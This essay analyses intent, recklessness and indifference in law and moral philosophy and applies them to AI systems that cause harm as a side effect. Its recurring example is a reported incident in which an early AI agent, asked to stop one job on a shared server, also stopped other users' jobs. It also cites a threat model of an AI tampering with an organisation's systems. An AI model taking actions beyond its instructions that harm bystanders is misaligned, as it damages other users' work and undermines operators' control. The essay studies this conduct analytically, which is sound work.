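# Intent, recklessness and indifference in catastrophic AI side effects

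## The question and how the law grades states of mind

Intent, recklessness and indifference are states of mind an agent can have towards a harm it causes. Criminal lawyers use these terms to grade guilt, and moral philosophers use them to judge actions. People who study AI risk have borrowed them to describe how an AI system might cause a catastrophe while pursuing an ordinary goal. It is an open question which of these states of mind, if any, describes an AI system that causes a disaster as a by-product, and which describes the people who built it or set it running.

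A small case has the same structure as the large ones. A researcher asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to stop one evaluation job on a shared server, and warns it to be careful. The agent stops the job in a way that also stops everyone else's similar jobs. An early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview did this at the AI company Anthropic.

Several explanations fit that record. The agent may have wanted to end the other jobs, perhaps because they took up memory it needed, in which case it would have tried another way if the first had failed. It may have had no interest in the other jobs but foreseen with near certainty that its command would end them. It may have seen some risk of ending them and gone ahead, in which case a higher estimate of the risk might have stopped it. Or it may have given the other users' jobs no weight, so that no estimate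 of the risk would have changed its choice. The logged commands and the loss are the same in all four cases, but the cases differ in how the agent is likely to behave next time and in what would have prevented the loss.

A side effect is a result of an action that is neither the agent's goal nor a means to it. The loss of the other jobs was a side effect unless the agent wanted them gone. If it killed them to free memory, the loss was a means. A threat model is an account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm, and threat models differ in whether they treat the harm as a goal, a means or a side effect. Anthropic's risk report on the same model describes a threat model in which an AI with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to "autonomously exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" the organisation's systems or decisions. Those verbs suggest a system that is after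 something, though a system could also tamper with a great deal while pursuing a harmless goal. Misalignment is a broader term for when an AI system pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers or users did not want. It covers every version of the server story, so calling the agent misaligned leaves open which version is true.

### Whose state of mind

The agent's state of mind, if it has one, is separate from that of the company that trained it or the person who runs it. A system may destroy data on purpose even though its developer tested it well and had good reason to trust it. Another system may cause harm on Tuesday because it never registered the other users, after its operator watched it make the same mistake on Monday and gave it the same access again. That operator is reckless whether or not the system has a mind.

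Mens rea is the state of mind that a crime requires in addition to the act. Existing criminal law attributes it only to people and their organisations. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes. In the code, "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations. A company that develops AI can therefore have a guilty state of mind, but an AI system cannot, so the legal categories apply to it only by analogy.

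Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, defined intent for machines and argued that if a system learns by itself to do something that would be a crime in a human with the matching mens rea, there may be no one to hold responsible. Prosecutors can often charge the person behind a culprit as an accomplice, but an accomplice's guilt depends on somebody else's crime, and the machine has committed none. Ashton thinks intent in the system might be useful evidence of its owner's state of mind, but would not prove that the owner had intent.

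People who monitor and test an AI system mainly need to know what it aims at, notices and weighs, because its next action depends on that. Courts assigning liability look mostly at the fault or state of mind of the people involved, except under strict liability, which requires proof of neither.

### Four levels in the Model Penal Code

According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), the Model Penal Code has influenced American criminal law most through its culpability provisions, above all section 2.02, which sets out four levels of culpability (purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence). New Hampshire's statute, *General Requirements of Culpability* (New Hampshire General Court), follows that section closely. The levels apply separately to each element of an offence (the conduct, the circumstances and the result). For example, a burglar may enter a building purposely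 but be only reckless about whether it is someone's home. With side effects, the element in question is nearly always the result.

A driver who hits and injures a pedestrian acted purposely if causing the injury was his "conscious object", in the words of the *Model Penal Code*. Courthouse News reported that Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court gave the example of a man who drives straight at a neighbour he hates. Kagan's example of knowledge is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going. He would prefer a clear road, and injuring the pedestrian does not help him escape, but he is aware that the injury is practically certain.

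Suppose instead that the driver is late for work and runs a red light at a crossing, aware that someone may be on it but hoping that nobody is. This is recklessness, which the Code defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. An ambulance driver with a dying patient may run the same light with the same chance of hitting someone and not be reckless, because the purpose of the trip counts towards justifying the risk. If the driver is deep in conversation and never notices the light, he is at most negligent. Negligence requires that he should have been aware of the risk, and that his failure to perceive it was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

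One of these steps can make a large difference to a prison sentence. The driver examples come from *Borden v. United States* (Kagan, 2021), which concerned a statute that imposes at least 15 years in prison on certain repeat offenders caught with a gun. The Court held that an offence that requires only recklessness cannot count as a "violent felony" under that statute.

Ashton collects from the legal literature several details about purpose that matter for deciding what a side effect is. A person can intend something he does not desire, such as a visit to the dentist. He intends the means as well as the end, so a defendant who bribed a mayor to expose corruption still intended to corrupt a public official. He can also intend a result he thinks unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but hits, has killed on purpose; otherwise people could attempt long shots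 with impunity. An AI agent that ends other users' jobs to free memory is like the defendant who bribed the mayor, because ending the jobs is its means of freeing memory, even though it does not aim to harm the other users.

Proof of a higher level satisfies a requirement for any lower one, so proof of purpose or knowledge is enough for a crime that requires recklessness. When a statute does not specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness. Failing to notice a risk is therefore ordinarily not a crime unless a legislature has said so.

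### Disputed borders

The American drafters made knowledge a separate level, but English law did not, at least for murder. A killer who intended death or really serious injury is guilty of murder, and one who was reckless is guilty of manslaughter. English judges therefore had to decide how sure of a side effect a person must be before it counts as intended, which took them nearly forty years. In 1960 the House of Lords, then the highest court, judged a man who had driven off with a policeman clinging to his car by what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that rule in 1967. In 1974 the Lords upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down a rival's house and killed the children inside. One of the three judges in the majority thought it enough that she foresaw serious harm as highly probable, another as probable, and the third as a serious risk.

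The House of Lords settled on a much stricter test in *R v. Woollin* (Browne-Wilkinson, Nolan and colleagues, 1998). The defendant had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously, but the trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if he had realised there was "a substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords quashed the murder conviction and substituted manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech, wrote that the judge's phrase "blurred the line between intention and recklessness". A jury may find intention in such a case only if serious harm was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant appreciated that it was.

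Steyn recognised that, under the strict test, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may escape a murder conviction because that death was not virtually certain. He thought this tolerable because manslaughter remains available and can carry a life sentence.

It remains unclear whether foresight of this kind is intention or only evidence of it. Steyn said that under the test, a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". The direction to juries is more cautious and leaves the finding to them. The commentary *Woollin* traces a similar tension to a 1985 case, in which the Lords treated foresight in general as evidence of intention but classed a result foreseen as morally certain as intended outright. The difference is slight for a human defendant, because few juries that are sure of the foresight will decline to find intention, but it could be large for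 a machine. If near-certain belief is enough, an investigator needs to find only that belief. Otherwise, somebody has to say what further thing would count as intention in a computer program.

Plans that are likely to fail raise another difficulty. Ashton uses an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect on the insurance. He does not want the passengers dead, but knows that they will almost certainly die if it explodes. If the bomb is badly made and has a one in ten chance of going off, the probability of deaths given his act is about 0.1, but the probability given that his plan succeeds is close to 1. A Law Commission formulation of 1993 uses the second probability. Under it, a person intends a result if he knows that it would occur in the ordinary course of events were he to succeed in his purpose.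 By that wording, an AI system has oblique intent if it pursues a plan that is unlikely to work but would ruin bystanders if it did. Under a test based only on the odds when it acts, the system is at most reckless. Ashton thinks oblique intent deserves particular attention in algorithms, because a system that does not aim at a crime is most likely to commit one as a side effect of pursuing its objective single-mindedly and without common sense.

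The dispute over the line between recklessness and negligence has been about whether a person who gives no thought to a risk can be reckless. e-lawresources' *R v G & R* describes two boys, aged 11 and 12, who lit some old newspapers by a shop while camping out, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming that the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and did over £1 million of damage. LawTeacher's *R v G 2004* notes that everyone involved in the case accepted that the boys had not appreciated any risk of this. Under *Caldwell*, a 1981 House of Lords decision, that was no defence, because a person who created an obvious risk and gave it no thought was also reckless. In 2003 the Lords overruled *Caldwell* and quashed the boys' convictions. For the purposes of criminal damage, a person is now reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is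 unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. The American Code also requires awareness, because it defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a risk.

AI developers do not always use the word this way. Anthropic called the episode on the server reckless, but explained in a footnote that it uses the term "somewhat loosely", for cases where a model appears to ignore common-sense or explicit safety constraints, without implying anything about the model's internal reasoning or its assessment of risk. This usage describes conduct and leaves out the awareness that separates recklessness from negligence, and it would apply equally well to the two boys.

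The legal test can also be applied to Anthropic, which wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk from these early versions when it first deployed them internally. It had seen loosely similar behaviour in training, which "raised some concern", but did not know how that would carry over to real use. If a disaster had followed, a court applying a recklessness standard would have had to decide whether that concern amounted to awareness of a substantial risk. Under a negligence standard, the court could have skipped that question and asked whether a reasonable developer would have known more.

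The negligence standard compares conduct with that of a reasonable person, who, as *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) points out, does not text while driving, even though the average person sometimes does. Rane would apply the standard directly to AI models, in part because this avoids the search for hidden intent, which is hard to define "in terms of weights and biases", the numbers inside a model. The approach has considerable merit for judging harm after the event, since it requires identifying only the missing precaution. But two systems may fall equally short of the standard for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

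Wilful blindness lies between recklessness and knowledge. A person is wilfully blind when they suspect the truth and deliberately avoid learning it. The leading American statement of the concept is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had bought an SEB fryer made for a foreign market, which carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying, and he found no problem. SEB could win only if Pentalpha had known that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent, and there was no direct evidence that it knew this before SEB first sued one of Pentalpha's customers.

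The Court rejected "deliberate indifference to a known risk" as too weak a substitute for knowledge. Eight of the nine justices still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, because the company had been wilfully blind. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it, whereas a reckless defendant "merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk". Justice Anthony Kennedy, the lone dissenter, argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that the Court had given no convincing reason to treat it as such.

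The *Model Penal Code*'s rule on the same subject is easier to satisfy because it does not require deliberate avoidance. A person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. A developer might think its model very probably deletes other people's files when a deadline is close. If the developer cancels the test that would settle the matter, it knows about this behavior under both rules. If it just never gets around to testing, it knows under the Code's rule but is only reckless under the Court's. Both rules concern existing facts, such as how a model tends to behave. For future results, such as a disaster, the Code still requires practical certainty.

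### Why indifference is not a fifth level

Caring is not part of any of the four tests. The word "indifference" appears much later in the Code, in section 210.2, on murder. A killing is murder if the killer acted purposely or knowingly, or if he acted recklessly "under circumstances manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life". An ordinary reckless killing is manslaughter, and a negligent one is a still lesser crime. Extreme indifference therefore raises a reckless killing to the same grade as an intentional one, even if the killer's belief about the risk is the same as in manslaughter.

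"Circumstances" in this phrase could also mean the outward facts. Extreme indifference would then be only a name for extreme danger, and no one would need to examine the killer's attitude. New York, whose statute uses the words "circumstances evincing a depraved indifference to human life", followed that reading for 23 years. In *People v Register* (1983), a man had shot another dead after a night of drinking, for no reason that anyone could explain. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held by four votes to three that depraved indifference was not a mental element. Murder of this type differed from manslaughter, in a phrase quoted in the same court's *People v Prindle*, "by the objective circumstances in which the act occurs".

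In practice the rule left juries to distinguish a substantial risk of death, which made a killing manslaughter, from a very substantial one, which made it murder. Prosecutors also began charging the same defendant with both intentional murder and depraved indifference murder, and juries sometimes acquitted on the first charge and convicted on the second when that made little sense. In one such case, the defendant had shot a man in the chest, then in the head as he fell, then eight more times on the floor. By 2004 the court was overturning such convictions, because someone who shoots a man ten times is not indifferent to whether he dies.

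That last point seems decisive against treating indifference as one of the Code's levels. Each level includes the ones below it, so someone who kills on purpose also satisfies the requirement of recklessness, but purpose rules out indifference.

The court abandoned *Register* in 2006, in *People v Feingold*. A man had tried to kill himself by turning on the gas in his twelfth-floor Manhattan flat. He survived, but hours later a spark set off an explosion that badly damaged the flats around his. No one else was seriously hurt. The trial judge found that the man had been extremely reckless, but that he had acted out of a "focus upon his troubles and himself" and not from lack of regard for others. The trial judge thought that *Register* made the second finding irrelevant. Judge G.B. Smith (2006), writing for a majority of four to three, held that it was central, because depraved indifference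 is "a culpable mental state". Since the trial judge had found that state of mind absent, the court reduced the conviction to the lesser offence of reckless endangerment in the second degree.

Both sides in *Feingold* agreed that an indifferent person acts "because one simply doesn't care whether grievous harm results or not", but they disagreed about a man who never thinks of others. Chief Judge Judith Kaye, dissenting, wrote that a failure to be at all concerned with other lives is "the very epitome of depraved indifference", whether it comes from malice or from total self-absorption. She accused the majority of limiting the term to people who have the danger to others in mind and deliberately go ahead. Smith answered that a court could infer indifference from facts like those in this case, but that this trial judge had not.

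The dispute bears on machines because an AI system whose objective leaves out bystanders resembles the self-absorbed man more than the malicious one. If indifference means that a harm has no weight in the agent's choice, however likely the agent believes it to be, then Kaye's description fits such a system better than the majority's does. Applying that description to AI does not require the moral condemnation in the word "depraved".

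Later New York cases confirm that recklessness and indifference need separate proof. In *People v Swinton*, the New York Court of Appeals relied on *Feingold* and found enough evidence of recklessness but not of depraved indifference. In *People v Heidgen*, Lippman (2013) applied the rule to three drivers who had killed people while drunk or drugged. One had driven more than two miles the wrong way along a parkway, past warning signs and honking horns, before he hit a limousine and killed its driver and a seven-year-old girl. The majority upheld all three murder convictions because a jury could have concluded that each driver understood the danger and totally disregarded it.

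Judge Robert Smith, dissenting, thought it much more likely that the two wrong-way drivers had been too drunk to know what they were doing. Both sides accepted that a driver who did not know he was on the wrong side of the road could not be guilty of this crime. In New York, depraved indifference therefore requires that a defendant be aware of a grave risk and not care about it.

Awareness and concern call for different kinds of evidence. To show awareness, Lippman pointed to things that a driver could hardly have missed, and to witnesses who said that the car seemed to follow their headlights. On concern, he drew a comparison with an earlier defendant who had killed someone while fleeing the police at high speed. The court had reduced that man's murder conviction to manslaughter, and Lippman noted that he had been trying to avoid hitting other cars. Swerving slows a fleeing driver down,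 so a driver who does it to avoid others shows that he cares at least a little about their safety.

### Belief and concern

The four levels have some connection to concern. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* summarises Kagan as explaining in *Borden* that recklessness and negligence are less culpable than purpose and knowledge because they involve insufficient concern with a risk of injury. This seems right as an account of why people blame reckless drivers. But insufficient concern is a matter of degree, and the tests in section 2.02 do not measure it. The commuter who runs the red light hoping that nobody is on the crossing has some concern for pedestrians. That commuter is reckless, and so is one who estimates the same risk but has no concern for them.

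Belief about risk and concern about harm are therefore separate scales. Knowledge means being practically certain of harm, recklessness means being aware of a substantial risk, and negligence means being unaware of the risk. Indifference is a lack of concern, and it can accompany any of these beliefs.

| What the agent believed | The other users' jobs had some weight, but too little | The other users' jobs had no weight |
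|---|---|---|
| Its command would almost certainly end them (knowledge) | It judged the task worth the loss | It would have accepted the loss for any gain at all |
| There was a substantial risk of ending them (recklessness) | It took the risk, and a higher estimate might have stopped it | It took the risk, and no estimate would have stopped it |
| Nothing, because it overlooked them (negligence, if it should have noticed) | Had it noticed, it might have looked for a narrower command | Had it noticed, it would have carried on |

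The two columns are hardest to tell apart from outside in the bottom row, because an agent that overlooked the other users behaves the same way whether or not it would have cared. Only a new trial in which the agent is told about the other users could distinguish them. Purpose would need a third column, for an agent that counted ending the other jobs as a reason to run the command. The rows matter much less in that column. An assassin who fires from a great distance, for example, intends the death however small he thinks his chance of success is.

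## Philosophical arguments about aiming at harm, foreseeing it and not caring

Under the English test in *Woollin*, a jury may convict a killer of murder whether he wanted the death or merely foresaw it as a virtual certainty. Many moral philosophers have thought that this difference matters more than the test implies. The doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that someone under attack may kill the attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

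Modern discussions usually start from two pilots on the same side in a war. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes the philosopher Michael Bratman's version, in which Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children in it will terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this but concluded that the military gain outweighs it. Both raids kill the same number of children with the same certainty. According to the doctrine of double effect, Terror Bomber acts wrongly and Strategic Bomber may be acting permissibly. In criminal law terms, Terror Bomber kills with purpose and Strategic Bomber with knowledge.

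Lack of intent is not a complete defence. Under the doctrine of double effect, the good must also outweigh the harm, so a doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not justify the death by saying he only foresaw it. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to minimise the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses Michael Walzer's argument that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm.

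Suppose another pilot bombs the plant without giving any weight to the children. Like Strategic Bomber, he does not intend their deaths, but he sees no reason to wait until the school is empty or to use a smaller bomb. His act would be impermissible under the doctrine, but for a reason other than his intention.

### Bratman's marks of an intention

Anyone who gives intention moral weight needs a way to distinguish it from foresight. In Bratman's (1987) planning theory, intentions are parts of larger, unfinished plans and have three roles in a person's practical thinking.

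Someone who intends to do something has to plan how to do it. Once Terror Bomber has decided to kill the children, he has to find out, for instance, when they are in class and which bomb will bring down the building. Strategic Bomber has to solve similar problems about the plant, but he never has to work out how to kill the children.

An intention also rules out conflicting plans. Bratman imagines each pilot considering a troop movement that would bring some military advantage but also alert the enemy, who would evacuate the school. Terror Bomber cannot order the movement without giving up his plan, but Strategic Bomber can, because evacuating the school would not protect the plant.

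Lastly, an intention guides effort. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber changes course to follow them, whereas Strategic Bomber flies on to the plant. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect*, a defence of the doctrine, describes a similar contrast, in which an agent both seeks and causes the effects he intends but only causes the side effects he foresees.

An observer can test for intention by looking at which problems an agent works on, which options it drops and what it adjusts its actions to achieve. By all three tests, Strategic Bomber expects the children's deaths without intending them. Bratman treats this as a conclusion about psychology and leaves open whether it makes a moral difference. Because the tests detect only intention, they don't distinguish a pilot who gives the children no weight from one who worries about them. To tell those two apart, an observer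 would have to look for signs that the pilot tried to avoid the deaths, such as a search for a night when nobody is in the building.

### The civilians need only seem dead

*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) reports an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that raises a difficulty for even the plainest case of intention. Strictly, Terror Bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. His plan would still succeed if they miraculously came back to life afterwards. He can therefore claim that he intends only the bombing and the appearance of death, and that the deaths are a side effect, as they are for Strategic Bomber.

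The usual reply is that the deaths are too close to what he intends to count as something separate. In Philippa Foot's example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of cavers behind him as flood water rises. The cavers have a stick of dynamite. Foot reasonably thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw his death. But she also saw that defenders of double effect would have considerable trouble saying how close is close enough, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

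Alexander Pruss offers a simpler answer in *Plans and their Accomplishment*. He argues that the bomber has chosen to make the civilians seem dead by killing them, so their deaths are his means and he intends them. This answer works for the bomber's case, but Pruss grants that it does not work for more sophisticated ones.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to do without closeness. In his version of the doctrine, an agent exercises direct agency when he deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they come to harm as a result. This needs a stronger justification than indirect agency, in which the victims play no useful part. Terror Bomber is a direct agent because he needs the bombs to go off around those civilians, whether or not he strictly intends that they die. Strategic Bomber is an indirect agent because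 involving the people in the school does not serve his purpose. Quinn's rationale is loosely Kantian. A direct agent presumes that other people are available for his purposes, which is an offence to them in addition to the harm.

Fischer and colleagues tested the repair on a series of cases. In one, Jack wants to be alone in the library with Mary, and Sam is in the way. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing near the coffeehouse and foresees that one of them will kill Sam. He sends Sam there anyway by lying about live music. Quinn's account makes Jack a direct agent, since moving Sam serves Jack's purpose and leads to Sam's death. But the death itself is no use to Jack, and the structure of his motives looks much more like Strategic Bomber's. Quinn could perhaps accept that Jack is a direct agent, because Jack does treat Sam as an object to be moved.

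Quinn's account is harder to accept in another pair of cases. A bomb in a box is about to destroy some valuable books in a library. One way to save them is to ask Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to fetch the box, and the bomb kills her once she has carried it far enough away. Another is to carry the box to the far end of the room, leave it on the table where Mary is working, and run. Asking her to fetch it is direct agency. Leaving it beside her is indirect, because her presence at the table serves no purpose, so on Quinn's account it should be easier to justify. Fischer and colleagues think the two are equally hard to justify, and they are surely right. Whoever left the bomb on Mary's table did not use her, but he gave her life no weight in deciding where to put it, and that indifference does not make his act any less wrong.

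Quinn's test also applies to people who have done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise certainly die. If the patient dies, the operation counts as harmful direct agency because the surgeon deliberately involved him in something that might kill him, even though the operation was justified. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, also rejects Quinn's rationale, arguing that some of the acts double effect is supposed to permit can be done for the same reasons Quinn finds objectionable, so a principle that condemns acting for those reasons would condemn these acts too.

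### Whether intention affects what an agent may do

By 2009, double effect had probably become a minority view among moral philosophers. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) defends the moral relevance of intention, but also sets out the arguments that did most to weaken double effect. In one of them, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a plant when the raid would also kill children. Thomson thought it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on what he finds by "looking inward" at his intentions. On this argument, the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the plant, the children and the war, which are the same for any pilot.

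Thomson's other well-known case is about Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he takes to be poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her, despite his intention. T.M. Scanlon adds the case of a woman who rescues a man she hates, solely to stop his heir, who is her political opponent, from spending the inheritance on his campaign. Saving him is plainly permissible. Scanlon also argues that permissibility concerns the options a person can choose between, and that nobody can choose which considerations to see as reasons. On Scanlon's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a bad intention can show what was wrong with how an agent deliberated without making the act impermissible.

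McMahan answers that a terror bomber who asks whether he may drop his bombs already has a reason for dropping them. He is asking whether he may bomb in order to kill children, and he may not. McMahan also argues that Alfred's case relies on an ambiguity, because an act can be permissible given the facts and impermissible given what the agent believes. The rescuer's motive is unattractive but not wrongful, since there is nothing wrong with keeping money from an opponent by saving somebody's life. These replies show that the doctrine is still defensible, but they do less to undermine Thomson's view that the pilot's reasons are facts about the world.

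McMahan himself concedes a good deal to people who care mainly about results. He describes a commander who has correctly judged that destroying a military facility justifies the loss of the children's hospital beside it. One available pilot has the right motive but would probably be shot down or miss. The other is highly competent but would fly the mission only to destroy the hospital. McMahan thinks the commander may send the competent pilot, even though that pilot would be acting impermissibly. This seems acceptable for a single raid in which both aims require the same bomb in the same place, but it would be a poor reason to put that pilot in command of a squadron, where the two aims could require different actions.

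An agent's aim affects what it will do when circumstances change, as a case from McMahan illustrates. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where one man is trapped. In Thomson's variant, the side track loops back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only if the trolley hits the man and stops. Thomson thought that an extra bit of track could not make a major moral difference. McMahan supposes that, after throwing the switch, the bystander discovers that she could free the man in time. Without the loop she would have every reason to free him, but with it she has a reason to leave him there, because she needs his body to stop the trolley. McMahan concludes that diverting the trolley in the looped case was wrong from the start.

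The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether judgments about such sparsely described cases are a reliable precedent for programming autonomous vehicles. The cases don't address what is owed to a car's passengers and to people on the pavement. However, the difference in how the two bombers can respond to a survivor doesn't depend on trolley cases. If a child climbs out of the rubble, Terror Bomber has a reason to drop another bomb, whereas Strategic Bomber can be glad that the child survived.

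One reply is that Strategic Bomber also evaded the air defences and repaired his bombsight to stay on a route that led to the children's deaths. The two pilots act differently only where their routes diverge, which never happens if the deaths are certain and immediate. So the argument from what an agent will do next supports using intention to predict behaviour more than using it to judge whether a given act was permissible. Thomson and Scanlon could accept the whole argument. Prediction may be all that someone needs to decide whether to let an agent act again.

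### Indifference as the fault

The worst thing about the man who left the bomb on Mary's table is that her life did not matter to him. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff bases recklessness on this kind of fault, which he calls "practical indifference". He begins with two explanations of why people are responsible for harm they knew they would cause. One is that they chose it, and the other is that by going ahead they showed they were willing to have someone else injured for the sake of their own ends. Strategic Bomber is responsible under both explanations, but they differ about a person who never noticed the risk.

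Duff's main example is a Scottish robbery in which a man named Miller hit the victim on the head with a piece of wood so hard that he died. Duff thinks Miller was reckless about the death even if he was so intent on the robbery that it never occurred to him that the blow might kill. On this view, Miller failed to notice the danger because he cared nothing for the victim's life, which is the same fault a conscious risk-taker shows. If recklessness were a matter of choice, he would not have been reckless about the death, because he did not choose to risk it. Duff compares him with a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he was in the pub with friends and it slipped his mind. Duff thinks the bride will not regard this as a lesser offence than staying away on purpose, since the bridegroom could not have forgotten the wedding if he had cared about her at all.

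One objection is that nobody can be indifferent to something that is not in his mind. Duff replies that this mistakes indifference for a feeling that has to be present at the time. Indifference shows in what a person does and fails to notice, just as a driver's knowledge of a sharp bend shows when she slows down before it, even if she never put the thought into words.

This does not make every careless person reckless. A sailor called Faulkner went into his ship's spirit room to steal rum, lit a match to see by, and burned the ship. A moment's thought would have made the danger obvious to him, but Duff calls him grossly negligent, not reckless. The fire also endangered Faulkner's own life, to which he was presumably not indifferent, and this counts in his favor. Duff suggests that a jury should ask whether anything other than indifference could explain why a person who acted in this way missed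 the risk. In Miller's case there is no other plausible explanation, but distraction may well explain why a parent overlooks a child's sudden illness.

Duff's test is also more lenient than the ordinary one in some cases. A man who throws debris off a roof, knowing that somebody might be below but thinking it unlikely, has consciously taken an unreasonable risk. Duff finds it harsh to convict him of the same offence as someone who expects to injure a passer-by, because the man has not shown utter disregard for anyone's safety.

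The weak point in this argument is the inference that someone who fails to notice a risk doesn't care about it. Loving parents have left babies in hot cars, so people do sometimes forget what they care about. Duff's question for the jury allows for this, since exhaustion or a change of routine may explain the lapse, but the answer then depends on how many other explanations someone has thought to look for. English law has generally required awareness of the risk for recklessness since the House of Lords overruled *Caldwell*.

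Larry Alexander (2000), in *Insufficient concern*, proposed to reduce all criminal culpability to a single fault, which is taking risks with other people's interests for reasons that are not good enough. A person acts with knowledge when he believes the harm is almost certain. He acts with purpose when the harm is part of his reason for acting, which is a bad reason even when the risk is small. This replaces the four levels of the *Model Penal Code* with one comparison, between the risks a person believes he is imposing and his reasons for imposing them. Indifference would be the extreme case, in which a person treats any reason as enough to justify any risk to others.

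Alexander later developed the idea in a book with Kimberly Ferzan and Stephen Morse. Its chapter *The Essence of Culpability* (2012) describes culpable acts as those that show insufficient concern for others' legally protected interests. One of the theory's radical consequences, according to Simons in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, is that punishment would not depend on whether any harm results. Walen explains that, for these theorists, normal people always control their choices but do not have the same control over how their actions turn out.

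Alexander and Duff both appeal to concern, but they disagree about Miller. Simons reports that, on Alexander's theory, a person is culpable only if consciously aware of the risk. A review in Jotwell classes it as a "choice" theory and notes that it would abolish crimes of negligence, on the ground that they do not show insufficient concern. On this view, if Miller never noticed that he might kill, he is culpable for the violence he knew he was inflicting but not for the death.

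The case for making choice essential is partly about fairness. People control what they choose much better than what they feel or happen to notice, and it seems unjust to punish them for what they could not control. Duff illustrates this argument, before rejecting it, with a man who sets fire to a hotel. On this view, if the man knows there are guests inside, feeling bad about them and hoping they escape does not excuse him. If he did not choose to endanger anyone, his indifference to the guests cannot make him guilty. Duff replies that some failures to notice are also within a person's control, because a person who fails to pay attention could often have done so, in the same sense that a person who takes a risk could have declined it.

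The philosopher Nomy Arpaly puts even less weight on choice. For Arpaly, praise and blame depend on the quality of a person's will, meaning how well or badly the action reflects morally relevant reasons. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that this is wrong. On this view, Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being. Similarly, a person is blameworthy when an act comes from ill will or a lack of good will, even if he did not consciously choose to be callous. A driver who fails to notice pedestrians because they do not matter to him would be to blame, but a driver who fails to notice them because of a sudden shock would not.

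Arpaly and Duff explain the bridegroom's case better than Alexander does. It would be strange if the bridegroom could reduce his blame by proving that he had not thought of his bride all day. Alexander's requirement of awareness is easier to defend as a limit on punishment, because a mistaken inference about what someone cares about can put him in prison.

### An agent that could never care

The bridegroom and Miller could have cared, but it is much less clear what to say about an agent that never had the capacity to care. Duff discusses a partly similar case, *Elliott v C*, in which a fourteen-year-old girl of limited intelligence started a fire that destroyed a shed. The defence argued that she would not have recognised the danger even if she had thought about it. The court reluctantly held that under *Caldwell* this made no difference, because the risk would have been obvious to an ordinary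 person. Duff thinks that she should not have counted as reckless, because her failure to see the risk reflected what she was able to understand and was not evidence of what she cared about.

Unlike the girl, who lacked the capacity to notice, an agent might notice every risk and estimate it accurately, yet be unable to treat harm to others as a reason against anything. McMahan considers a similar case in arguing against Scanlon. He imagines a bystander who could save a stranger's life with a trivial sacrifice but cares nothing for the stranger, would gain nothing from the rescue, and does not see the stranger's need as a reason to help. If permissibility depends only on what a person can choose, and the bystander cannot choose to see this reason, then it seems that letting the stranger die is not wrong. McMahan finds that conclusion absurd. He would condemn the bystander for failing to deliberate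 in a way that she could have and that should eventually have led her to see the reason.

That explanation depends on the bystander having the capability. If she lacks it, the stranger's death is just as bad, and anyone who can prevent it has as much reason to do so, but McMahan's ground for condemning her no longer applies. Duff would also have trouble condemning her, because his defence of blame for inattention relies on powers that a person had and did not use.

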